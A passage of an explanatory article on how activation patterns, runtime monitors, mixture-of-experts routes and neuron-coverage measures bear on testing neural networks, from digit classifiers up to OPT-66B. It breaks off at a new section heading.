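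Geng and colleagues find a partial pattern for the digit 1 by running all the training pictures of a 1 through the network. They fix a neuron as on if at least a chosen share of the pictures switch it on, and as off if at least that share leave it off. All other neurons can be either on or off. Lowering the required share fixes more neurons, so the partial pattern becomes stricter and fewer pictures match it.

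| Share of training pictures that must agree | Test pictures of a 1 that match (of 1,135) | Test pictures of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 99% | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 95% | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 90% | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With the 99 percent rule, Geng and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network outputs "1" for every input that matches the partial pattern. The proof therefore covers 84 percent of the test pictures of a 1, none of which were used in training. With the 100 percent rule the proof fails, because Marabou found matching inputs that the network classifies as other digits.

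Proofs about small changes to a training picture cannot do this. In one example from Geng and colleagues, the training picture closest to a test picture of a 1 differed from it by 53 percent of the brightness range in at least one pixel. Changing that training picture by at most 20 percent per pixel was enough to make the network call it an 8. Any region around the training picture small enough to exclude such errors is therefore too small to include the test picture.

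The 84 percent figure applies only to the digit 1, whose pictures look more alike than those of other digits. Under the same rule, for each of the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of test pictures match that digit's partial pattern, and a few pictures of different digits also match it. For CIFAR-10, no useful partial pattern existed under the 100 percent rule. Even under the 90 percent rule, Geng and colleagues could prove only three of seven cases when each pixel could change by up to 12 percent, and each proof ruled out only one wrong label.

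The proof establishes that the network will answer "1" for every matching input, whether or not the picture shows a 1. Many matching inputs are meaningless arrangements of pixels. If a handwritten 7 happened to match, the proof would guarantee a wrong answer.

Some of the fixed neurons may be unnecessary. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) free them one at a time and keep each one free if the verifier can still complete the proof. They report that far fewer fixed neurons are enough, and that the proven region grows by several orders of magnitude. For VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, they could only estimate which neurons matter, because current verifiers cannot handle a network that large.

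### Monitors that warn of unfamiliar patterns

A developer can also record the patterns visited during training and check for new ones while the network is in use. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built such a monitor as follows:

1. After training, run the training pictures through the network again and record the pattern of one layer near the output. Keep a separate list for each label, and include only pictures that the network classified correctly.
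2. Optionally, add every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most one, two or three neurons.
3. In use, look up each new input's pattern in the list for the label the network has chosen, and give a warning if it isn't there.

A monitor that recorded full patterns would warn about nearly every picture. Later layers on their own repeat their patterns more often, as He and colleagues found when they examined a five-layer network one layer at a time. Cheng and colleagues monitored the last 40 neurons before the output of an MNIST classifier and, for stop signs only, 21 neurons of a traffic-sign classifier. They published percentages, which match the following counts if there were 10,000 digits and 240 traffic-sign pictures.

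| Pictures | Neurons allowed to differ | Warnings | Wrong answers among the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 766 (7.7%) | 82 (10.7%) |
| Digits | 1 | 201 (2.0%) | 44 (21.9%) |
| Digits | 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| Stop signs | 0 | 79 (32.9%) | 8 (10.1%) |
| Stop signs | 1 | 36 (15.0%) | 7 (19.4%) |
| Stop signs | 2 | 17 (7.1%) | 7 (41.2%) |
| Stop signs | 3 | 11 (4.6%) | 6 (54.5%) |

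The digit classifier made 119 errors. With no differences allowed, 82 of them came with a warning. The other 37 were among the 9,234 pictures with familiar patterns, an error rate of 0.4 percent, so an error was about 27 times as likely when the pattern was unfamiliar. This partly supports the worry about unvisited states. But the network still got 89 percent of the unfamiliar cases right, and almost a third of its errors occurred in patterns it had visited in training.

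Allowing more neurons to differ makes each warning more likely to be justified but misses more errors. With two differences allowed, nearly a third of the warnings on digits were justified, but 100 of the 119 errors triggered no warning. The stop-sign results show the same trade-off, though based on only six to eight errors.

Some later monitors, described in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), store the lowest and highest value that each neuron took during training and warn when a value falls outside that range. Others keep the on/off patterns but set a separate threshold for each neuron based on its usual values, which also suits neurons that are never exactly off. According to the survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), monitors of this kind have been among the best at detecting inputs unlike the training data.

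Cheng and colleagues argue that monitors are especially useful for self-driving cars, because real roads will probably differ from any test set. A warning means that the pattern is missing from the list, whatever the inputs, and a sudden rise in warnings can alert developers that the inputs have changed. The error rates in the table, however, apply to real use only if the inputs there resemble the test pictures.

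## A 66-billion-parameter language model: possible patterns against those real text reaches

A digit classifier produces one activation pattern per picture, while a language model produces one per token, and providers now process hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. OPT-66B, which Meta released in 2022, is a good model for checking whether this much use would eventually cover most of what a model can do. It is old and weak by current standards, but its weights and design are public, and its neurons are ReLUs, so each one is either on or off.

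### Billions of parameters, millions of neurons

Nearly all of the model's 66 billion parameters are weights, and it has far fewer neurons. Each of its 64 layers has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. The feed-forward block takes in 9,216 numbers, passes them through 36,864 ReLU neurons, and turns the results back into 9,216 numbers. The model therefore has 64 × 36,864 = 2,359,296 of these neurons.

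These figures are consistent with the model's name. Each neuron has 9,216 incoming and 9,216 outgoing weights, so the feed-forward blocks have about 43.5 billion parameters. Attention uses four tables of 9,216 by 9,216 weights per layer, or 21.7 billion across all layers, and the vocabulary adds about half a billion. The sum is 65.7 billion.

OPT-66B has 2.36 million neurons and uses the same ones, with the same weights, at every token position. Over a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest it accepts, those neurons take 4.8 billion on/off values. A model like this therefore has billions of neurons only if each neuron is counted again at every position.

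### How many patterns text can produce

At a single position, 2.36 million neurons have 2^2,359,296 possible patterns, or about 10^710,000. Written out, that number would fill more than 200 pages.

As with the smaller model of Lomeli and colleagues, nearly all of these patterns are unreachable because there are too few possible prompts. OPT-66B's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000^2,048, or 10^9,600, possible prompts of 2,048 tokens. At most about one in 10^700,000 of the possible patterns is therefore reachable.

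The limit of 10^9,600 also applies when we count the on/off values at every position. These 4.8 billion values have about 10^1,450,000,000 possible combinations, but each full-length text produces only one of them.

This limit depends on the length of the prompt. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 50,000, so at roughly 151,000 tokens there would be as many prompts as possible patterns. OPT-66B can't read a text that long, but several recent models accept a million tokens. With the same vocabulary, there are about 10^4,700,000 prompts of that length, so for a model with as many neurons as OPT-66B, counting prompts would no longer show that any pattern is unreachable.

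Even then, most patterns would be unreachable because of the network's shape. The earlier formula for a single layer applies to each feed-forward block. With m = 36,864 neurons and n = 9,216 inputs, it gives about 2^(0.81m) patterns. If patterns in different layers could combine freely, the 64 layers would have about 10^576,000 patterns in total. The layers constrain each other, so the true number must be lower. At most about one in 10^134,000 of the possible patterns is therefore reachable, however long the prompt is.

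None of these limits gives the actual number of reachable patterns, since different prompts could share a pattern. In image classifiers of ordinary size, nearly every picture had its own pattern. OPT-66B has far more neurons than those classifiers, so most prompts probably have their own pattern too.

### How many patterns use could have visited

In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 107 trillion a day. That was up from roughly 480 trillion a month a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a month the year before that. Google's service for outside developers alone was processing 19 billion tokens a minute in May. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reports that this rate has since reached 32 billion.

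The figures for China are larger but less certain. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June, and WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026) attributes the same number to the country's National Data Administration. But Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026), citing data from the same agency, gives 140 trillion a day for March. Use may have more than tripled in three months, or the two figures may measure different things.

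Google and China together would process about 600 trillion tokens a day. To allow for everyone else, we can assume ten quadrillion. If all of these tokens went through OPT-66B for a century and each produced a new pattern, the model would visit about 4 × 10^20 patterns. That is negligible compared with either the 10^710,000 possible patterns or the 10^9,600 possible prompts. It would be enough to run every possible prompt of up to four tokens, but only about a thousandth of those with five. Even if volume kept growing as fast as Google's, which rose 330-fold in two years, the total would take more than 7,000 years to reach 10^9,600.

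The real number of patterns that any one model visits is much lower, because many models share this volume of text and each has its own neurons. Much of the text is also repeated. TechNode notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, repeatedly read context and call tools. A model that rereads the same text from the beginning goes through the same patterns again.

So even worldwide use covers a negligible share of the possible patterns, and a developer's tests cover far less. But as with image classifiers, new patterns are also normal when the model works well, because a prompt longer than a few dozen tokens is usually one that nobody has entered before. The value of testing depends on how well results in visited patterns predict results in new ones, which the counts don't measure.

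### Neurons that stayed off for 20 million tokens

Covering every neuron is much easier than covering every pattern, but it is still hard with ordinary text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) ran more than 20 million tokens through OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded which neurons ever activated. The texts included Wikipedia articles, maths problems, legal documents, medical abstracts, European Parliament proceedings, online discussions and program code.

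In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70 percent of the neurons never activated. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons activated less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that this reflects what the layers do. Early layers deal mainly with individual words and short phrases, which are few enough that some can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, and there are far too many of these for each to have its own neurons.

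To test this idea, they looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it activated at least 95 percent of the time when one of a small group of tokens was present, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations. OPT-66B has 5,351 such neurons. Most of them respond to variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. A test text without the word "weather" will probably not activate the neuron that detects it, however long the text is.

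The dead neurons may respond to something even rarer. Voita and colleagues leave open whether these neurons can never come on or whether the right text just didn't occur in their data. The difference matters to a tester. A neuron that comes on for one token in 100 million has about an 82 percent chance of staying off throughout 20 million tokens, if the tokens are roughly independent. Yet if a model processed 600 trillion tokens a day, that neuron would come on 6 million times a day. The vocabulary can have similar gaps, because some tokens hardly ever appeared in the training text.

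For some neurons, the weights alone could prove that they are dead. Before each feed-forward block, OPT-66B rescales the block's 9,216 inputs so that, as a vector, their length is at most √9,216 = 96. It then applies a fixed multiplier and a fixed shift to each input. The highest sum each neuron could have is therefore easy to calculate. If that sum is negative, no text can turn the neuron on. If it is positive, the neuron may still be dead, because text may never produce the inputs needed to turn it on.

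Dead neurons reduce the number of possible patterns enormously, but the patterns still far outnumber prompts. Suppose that 70 percent of the neurons in the entire first half of OPT-66B can never activate, which is more than Voita and colleagues found. The remaining 1.53 million or so neurons would have about 10^460,000 possible patterns.

### How rarely active neurons reduce the count

Live neurons are also on only some of the time, and the fewer neurons are on at once, the fewer patterns are likely to occur. One hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, but only about 75 million of these have exactly five neurons on. If each neuron is on 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, most of the patterns we see will have close to five neurons on.

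A standard formula from information theory extends this to any number of neurons. If each of N neurons is on with probability p, then nearly all the patterns that occur belong to a set of roughly 2^(hN) typical patterns, where

h = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5, h is 1, so all 2^N patterns count as typical. At p = 0.05, h is about 0.29. For OPT-66B's 2.36 million neurons, the formula gives these values:

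| How often each neuron is on | Typical patterns | Prompt length at which there are as many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^710,000 | 151,000 tokens |
| 10% | 10^333,000 | 71,000 tokens |
| 5% | 10^203,000 | 43,000 tokens |
| 1% | 10^57,000 | 12,000 tokens |
| 0.12% | 10^9,500 | 2,000 tokens |

For prompts of 2,048 tokens, this limit would be as tight as the one from the number of prompts only if the neurons were on about 0.12 percent of the time. For much longer prompts, the limit from rarely active neurons can be the tighter one.

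The true number of typical patterns is lower than the formula suggests, for two reasons. Some neurons come on more often than others, which always reduces the total for a given average rate. Neurons also depend on each other. For example, the 5,351 token-detecting neurons could form 2^5,351 combinations if they were independent, but each responds mainly to the current token. Since there are only about 50,000 different tokens, at most about 50,000 combinations occur, apart from the exceptions that the 95 percent rule allows.

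A rate of 5 percent is realistic for a newer model with ReLU neurons, because the one that Lomeli and colleagues trained in 2025 had a rate of 5.2 percent. With smooth activation functions, the rate depends on the threshold for "off". If only the 40 to 50 percent of values that the method for personal devices sets to zero count as off, each neuron is on 50 to 60 percent of the time, and h is at least 0.97. That rules out hardly any patterns, since 2.36 million such neurons would still have about 10^690,000 typical patterns.

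In typical use, a model therefore visits patterns from a much smaller set than its number of neurons implies. Even if neurons are on only 1 percent of the time, that set is still far too large for any test programme to cover.

### Whether patterns are too fine a unit

These counts treat two inputs as having different patterns if just one of 2.36 million neurons is on for one input and off for the other, even if the model's predictions are practically the same. If large groups of patterns lead to the same behaviour, testers could try to cover every group instead of every pattern, and there might be few enough groups to do so.

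Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found some evidence of such groups in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds its results to. Their experiment gradually replaced one prompt's list with another's:

1. Run two prompts, A and B, and save the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each.
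2. Run prompt A again, but replace the saved list at the last token with a mixture of the two lists. Start with pure A and move to pure B in small steps, using 50 mixtures in all.
3. For each mixture, measure how far the residual stream after the last layer has moved from its value in the normal run of A.

If the model responded evenly to such changes, this distance would grow steadily from one end to the other. For prompts with clearly different continuations, the distance hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", for which the model's top predictions for the next word were "quiet" and "a". When the last words had similar meanings, such as "mist" and "dust" in "a cloud of …", the distance grew almost steadily.

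Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of possible lists is divided into stable regions. Small changes barely affect the output within a region but can greatly affect it at a boundary. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, the median curve was nearly straight in untrained models and had a sharper jump in larger models and in models with more training.

They then compared these regions with activation patterns in the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B. Because its neurons use a smooth function, the researchers defined each pattern by the signs of the neurons' sums. Between the first mixture and the last, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 signs changed, while the output typically jumped only once. The number of pattern changes along the way must be at least as large, because this count omits the other 23 layers and any neuron that switched and switched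 back.

This shows that many pattern changes can have little effect on the output, but it doesn't show that there are few stable regions. As with activation regions, a low count along a line is weak evidence about the whole space, because a line between two prompts could cross just one boundary between stable regions even if there were an enormous number of regions. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence about the size of the regions indirect, and say that estimating the size or number directly would strengthen the claim.

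Most of the mixtures probably don't correspond to any prompt, so the flat parts of the curve may largely cover states that no text can produce. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma models. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, the groups may become smaller as models improve, and testers would need to cover more of them.

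Small regions are the main concern when looking for rare failures. A line between two ordinary prompts is very unlikely to pass through a tiny region where the model behaves badly, so an experiment like this could find only large, stable regions and still miss it. The output can also be stable and wrong. But if a tester knew that a region was stable, they could treat one test as evidence about all the prompts in it, whereas a single activation pattern covers very few prompts.

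*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) later measured how well a single linear formula could replace an entire feed-forward block. In a ReLU block, each activation pattern has its own linear formula. If one formula worked almost as well for every input, the differences between the patterns in that block would hardly matter. Whipp's models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so this is only an analogy, but it gives an idea of how much switching between patterns contributes.

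Whipp ran Wikipedia text through three small models with 12 blocks each and, for each block, used least squares to fit a linear formula that predicts the block's output from its input. On text not used for the fitting, the formula explained 99.6 percent of the variation in the output of GPT-2's third block, but only 22 percent in the ninth. The pattern across blocks was completely different in Pythia-160m, which has blocks of the same size and the same activation function. Replacing the second block with its formula made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting text, but ruined Pythia-160m's predictions.

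So patterns are probably far too fine a unit for some blocks, while in others the switching determines most of the output. Whipp also shows that a high score can be misleading. A few output values vary much more than the rest, so a formula can score well by fitting those few and missing many others. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so it would barely change if a block departed from its formula only once in a million tokens, even though that might be where a failure occurs.

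Some language models send each token through only a few of many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts. Software can log which experts each token uses, and this coarser state is much easier to record.

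## A mixture-of-experts model whose routes were logged

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many experts but runs only a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters with little extra computation per token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with published designs on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all of this type.

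### How a token gets its route

A small component called the router chooses the experts, in three steps per token and layer:

1. The router multiplies the token's current list of numbers by a table of weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects a fixed number of experts with the highest scores.
3. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, with more weight on experts that scored higher.

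Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the two with the highest scores run. In a common design, each selected expert's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so the first two experts get weights of 73 and 27 percent.

A token's route is the list of experts selected for it in every layer. All the neurons of an unselected expert are idle, but the route doesn't determine which neurons are on inside a selected one. Li, Ma and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that selecting 8 of 64 experts allows about 4.4 billion combinations in a single layer. Many models also have shared experts, which add no routes because they run for every token.

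### Millions of routes in seven million tokens

In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) logged the routes of two small models, each with 0.9 billion parameters. Each model has 24 layers with 16 experts per layer, and four experts in each layer run for each token. They recorded only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which gives 16^24, or about 10^29, possible routes. Counting all four experts gives about 10^78. Each expert has 768 neurons, so 73,728 neurons are in use for any one token. Together with the choice of experts, that allows about 10^22,300 on/off patterns, far more than the number of routes by either count.

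In the first model, Indep-MoE, every layer has its own router, as is usual. In the second, PathB4-MoE, each group of four consecutive layers shares one router. The shared router can still choose different experts in each layer, because the token's numbers change from layer to layer. Gu and colleagues ran 7.18 million tokens of evaluation text through both models.

| | Indep-MoE (separate routers) | PathB4-MoE (shared routers) |
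|---|---|---|
| Distinct routes | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |
| Tokens that repeated an earlier route | about 916,000 (13%) | about 2,071,000 (29%) |
| Routing entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |

Gu and colleagues conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible routes. The repeated routes are better evidence for this than the small fraction itself. If tokens chose among the 10^29 routes at random, the chance of even one repeat would be less than one in a quadrillion, but there were nearly a million repeats in one model and two million in the other. The small fraction alone doesn't show clustering, because 7.18 million tokens can visit at most 7.18 million routes.

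Routing entropy measures how widely the tokens spread over the routes. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally common routes, which comes to 4.82 million and 2.31 million for the two models. But the size of the sample limits this measure too. If all 7.18 million tokens had taken different routes, the entropy would have been 22.78 bits, and Indep-MoE's entropy was within 0.6 bits of that. A longer text would probably have given a higher value, so 4.82 million is a poor estimate of how many routes the model uses.

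### The chance that the next route is new

For a tester, it is more useful to know how likely the next token is to take a route that isn't in the log yet. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass as the total probability of everything that hasn't appeared in a sample. We can't calculate it directly without knowing the probability of every route, but we can estimate it with the Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The estimate is the share of logged tokens whose route appears exactly once in the log.

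To see why this works, suppose we leave each token out of the log in turn. Its route is new to the remaining tokens only if no other token took it, so the share of tokens with new routes is exactly the share whose routes were seen once. Similarly, if route i has probability pᵢ and the n tokens are independent, the expected number of routes seen once is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all routes. Dividing by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 tokens.

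Gu and colleagues did not publish the number of routes seen once, but their totals set a lower limit. Let U be the number of distinct routes and S the number seen once. The other U − S routes each account for at least two tokens, so

n ≥ S + 2(U − S), and therefore S ≥ 2U − n.

For Indep-MoE, 2 × 6,263,708 − 7,180,000 is about 5.35 million, or 74 percent of the tokens. For PathB4-MoE, the result is about 3.04 million, or 42 percent. S also can't exceed U, so the estimates lie between 74 and 87 percent for Indep-MoE and between 42 and 71 percent for PathB4-MoE.

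If tokens were independent, the Good–Turing estimate would typically be off by at most 0.03 percentage points for a sample this large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the bound behind this figure, a mean squared error of no more than about 0.62/n. But the tokens in a text depend on each other, so the percentages are only a rough guide. According to *Just Wing It* (2024), the estimate can then have a bias that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In the sequence A A B B C C, for example, nothing appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, yet a new letter follows every completed pair. Similarly, if routes repeat mainly within a document, the estimate will be too low for the start of a new document.

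Even so, the chance of a new route remained high after seven million tokens, about as much text as fifty novels. In the next thousand tokens, we should expect at least 740 new routes for Indep-MoE and at least 420 for PathB4-MoE. *STADS* (2018) applies the same estimate to conventional software, as an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered after tests have found none. For these two models, that bound would be at least 42 percent, which is too high to be useful.

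### Why a new route is a poor warning

New routes are so common that they can't be a strong sign of failure. Even if every failure occurred on a new route, the failure rate among tokens on new routes would be only the overall failure rate divided by the share of tokens on new routes. Where that share is at least 74 percent, a token on a new route is at most about 1.35 times as likely to fail as the average token. For PathB4-MoE, the limit is about 2.4. These limits hold for any definition of failure that applies to single tokens, no matter how rare the failures are.

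The run-time monitors for image classifiers did better because they gave far fewer warnings. A monitor that flagged every new route in Indep-MoE would give a warning for about three of every four tokens, and if failures were rare, nearly all the warnings would be false.

One likely reason models can cope with new routes is that the parts of those routes are familiar, since each expert has processed a great deal of text. If the 7.18 million tokens were spread evenly, each expert would rank first in its layer about 450,000 times. Each pair of experts in two neighbouring layers would occur about 28,000 times, and each combination over four layers about 110 times. The possible combinations would outnumber the tokens only over six or more layers.

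### What happens when a token takes a different route

Choosing experts at random ruins a model. Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts in every layer and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between. It rose by about 5,300 percent in Indep-MoE and 237 percent in PathB4-MoE. (The paper prints the first figure as 5.328 percent, but also states that PathB4-MoE was 22.5 times as robust, which fits only 5,328.)

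Smaller changes have much less effect on most tokens. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested such changes in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and uses 8 of 128 experts in each. They took the model's own correct solutions to hard maths problems. For each token, they replaced the last layer's experts with each of 32 alternative sets of eight in turn, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the token that came next in the solution.

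They grouped the tokens by the average probability across the 32 alternatives. Confident tokens averaged above 90 percent, ambiguous ones between 50 and 90 percent, and fragile ones at most 50 percent.

| Group | Share of tokens | Probability with the usual experts | Probability with the best of the 33 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
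| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For nearly four-fifths of the tokens, even the best alternative route made almost no difference. It raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points for fragile tokens. The gap for fragile tokens was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and in a middle layer (12.8), where later layers can still compensate. Three other models showed the same contrast, with gaps of 11.8 to 24.9 points on fragile tokens and at most 0.4 on confident ones.

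Yoon and colleagues interpret this as a fault in the router. On fragile tokens, its choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas a random pick would be best 3 percent of the time. But its choice was among the top ten 36.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 30 percent expected by chance. The best set is also easy to pick once the correct next token is known, so the gap is better evidence that the choice of experts matters than that a router could realistically have chosen much better. When Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last router, the model's success rate on competition maths problems rose slightly.

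For someone looking for rare failures, the worst alternative matters more than the best, but the published results don't include the worst one. Three of the 32 alternatives could give the correct token almost no chance, and the token would still count as confident if the other 29 were near 100 percent, because the average would be above 90 percent. The experiment also changed only one layer at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing many layers at once.

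### The same text can take different routes

Routes also change unintentionally. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran the same text through Qwen3-30B-A3B with identical weights in two software packages, one for generating text and one for training. They found that 94 percent of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order can slightly change the total. If two experts are almost tied for the last place among those selected, that small change can swap them.

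*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE. The two packages used the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8 percent of 6,000 sampled positions. The effect on the output was usually small, but the odds of a token changed by a factor of more than 2.7 for 1.13 percent of tokens, compared with 0.028 percent in an ordinary model from the same family.

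Rounding differences affect ordinary models too, so not all of this comes from the routes. Yu and colleagues found larger differences where the routes differed in more layers, but they didn't change the routes to test whether they were the cause. Ma and colleagues made the training software reuse the experts recorded during generation, which halved the average difference between the two sets of output probabilities, bringing it almost to the level of an ordinary model.

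If the provider runs the model on different software, the same prompts may therefore take different routes in use from those a tester logged. Ma and colleagues note that even within one software package, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the computer is processing together. The earlier argument that a model can't reach more patterns than there are prompts holds only if each prompt always leads to the same computation. A prompt that passed in testing could still fail in use if the failure depends on a near-tie between experts.

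### Fewer routes to cover

Testers could track shorter stretches of a route, which repeat more often than whole routes. Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish by their highest-scoring experts in nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens in the same group tended to have related meanings even when they looked nothing alike, as with "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon in a time of day followed different routes from a colon that introduces a list. Testing one token might therefore provide information about others in its group, although tokens with similar meanings don't necessarily fail together.

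Developers can also limit which routes a model may use. Gu and colleagues trained a model with shared routers for 5,000 steps, just over 1 percent of its training, and identified the most frequent routes. They then continued training with only those routes allowed. Average accuracy on eight standard tasks was 46.2 percent with 10 routes, 48.2 percent with 100, and 48.9 percent with 500, which is about the same as the 48.7 percent without any limit.

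A tester could easily visit all 500 routes of such a model and report full route coverage. But each route would handle an enormous number of prompts, and a correct answer to one wouldn't guarantee a correct answer to the rest.

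## Neuron coverage as a measure of test quality

Coverage figures come from ordinary software, where engineers have long used them to judge whether they have tested enough. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Suppose a program calculates a delivery fee in three steps:

1. Start with a fee of 5.
2. If the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, add 10.
3. If the delivery is express, double the fee.

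One test with a heavy express parcel runs every line, which gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage is stricter, because it requires each condition to be true in one test and false in another. Testing a heavy standard parcel and a light express parcel achieves that. But if the developer meant to double only the basic fee, the program is wrong only for heavy express parcels, so these two tests miss the mistake despite full branch coverage.

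Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage, because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, and may still miss one in a line they do run. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that code coverage is still widely used, although other researchers doubt that it is a good guide to how many faults a set of tests finds.

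### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is a poor measure of test quality for a neural network, because the program performs the same operations on every input, so a single picture runs practically all of the code. In 2017, Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana therefore built DeepXplore, a testing tool that counts the neurons tests activate instead of the lines of code they run. It alters images to activate neurons that earlier tests did not, and keeps an altered image if several similarly trained networks disagree about it. Disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the image to find an error.

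Neuron coverage for a set of tests T and a threshold t is

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (total number of neurons).

In the three-neuron layer introduced earlier, the input (2, 2) switches on all three neurons. With a threshold of 0, this one test therefore achieves 100 percent neuron coverage, although it visits only one of the seven reachable patterns. A set of tests that visited all seven would get the same score.

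Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise argue that, for networks in general, a tester who maximises neuron coverage may end up aiming for the single pattern in which every neuron is on. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image containing both covers both neurons, so the tester has no reason to try a stop sign on an empty road. Even without such an image, full neuron coverage never needs more tests than there are neurons, provided that each neuron has some input that switches it on.

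The score also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold. Across their eight networks, ordinary test images covered an average of 86 percent of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23 percent at 0.2 and 1.2 percent at 0.75. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some neurons, such as the dead ones in OPT-66B, may be impossible to switch on.

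### Finer criteria

Researchers have since proposed many stricter criteria. The table shows several of them applied to the four tests used earlier, (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (6, 0), assuming the training inputs covered all values from 0 to 6.

| Criterion | What it counts | Score of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons that come on | 3 of 3 |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after cutting each neuron's range in training into k equal sections | 7 of 30 (k = 10) |
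| Boundary coverage | Neurons pushed below their lowest or above their highest value in training | 0 of 6 |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their highest value in training | 0 of 3 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the k strongest in their layer at least once | 2 of 3 (k = 1) |
| Top-k patterns | Different sets of k strongest neurons | 2 (k = 1) |
| Pair coverage | On/off combinations of every two neurons in a layer | 8 of 12 |
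| Activation patterns | On/off combinations of all the neurons | 3 of 7 reachable |

The k-multisection score shows that the tests barely varied γ, which plain neuron coverage does not reveal. But this criterion still treats each neuron separately. Each test reaches one section per neuron, so ten tests could fully cover a network of any size if a tester could set every neuron freely.

Criteria that track combinations of neurons come closer to counting patterns, but they quickly require a lot of computation. Pair coverage for one layer of OPT-66B would have to track about 2.7 billion combinations. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) left such criteria out of *Antidote or Placebo?*, their study of coverage in language models, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in each combination.

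NeuraL Coverage, or NLC, which Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed in 2023, has no cells at all. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how strongly they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of their outputs. It is positive if the two outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Each neuron is also paired with itself, which gives its variance. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

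NLC is about 6.8 for the four tests, but would be only 0.17 without the test (6, 0), which raises α to 14.4. A single extreme test can therefore determine most of the score, and NLC has no maximum to compare the score with.

### When it helps to test every cell

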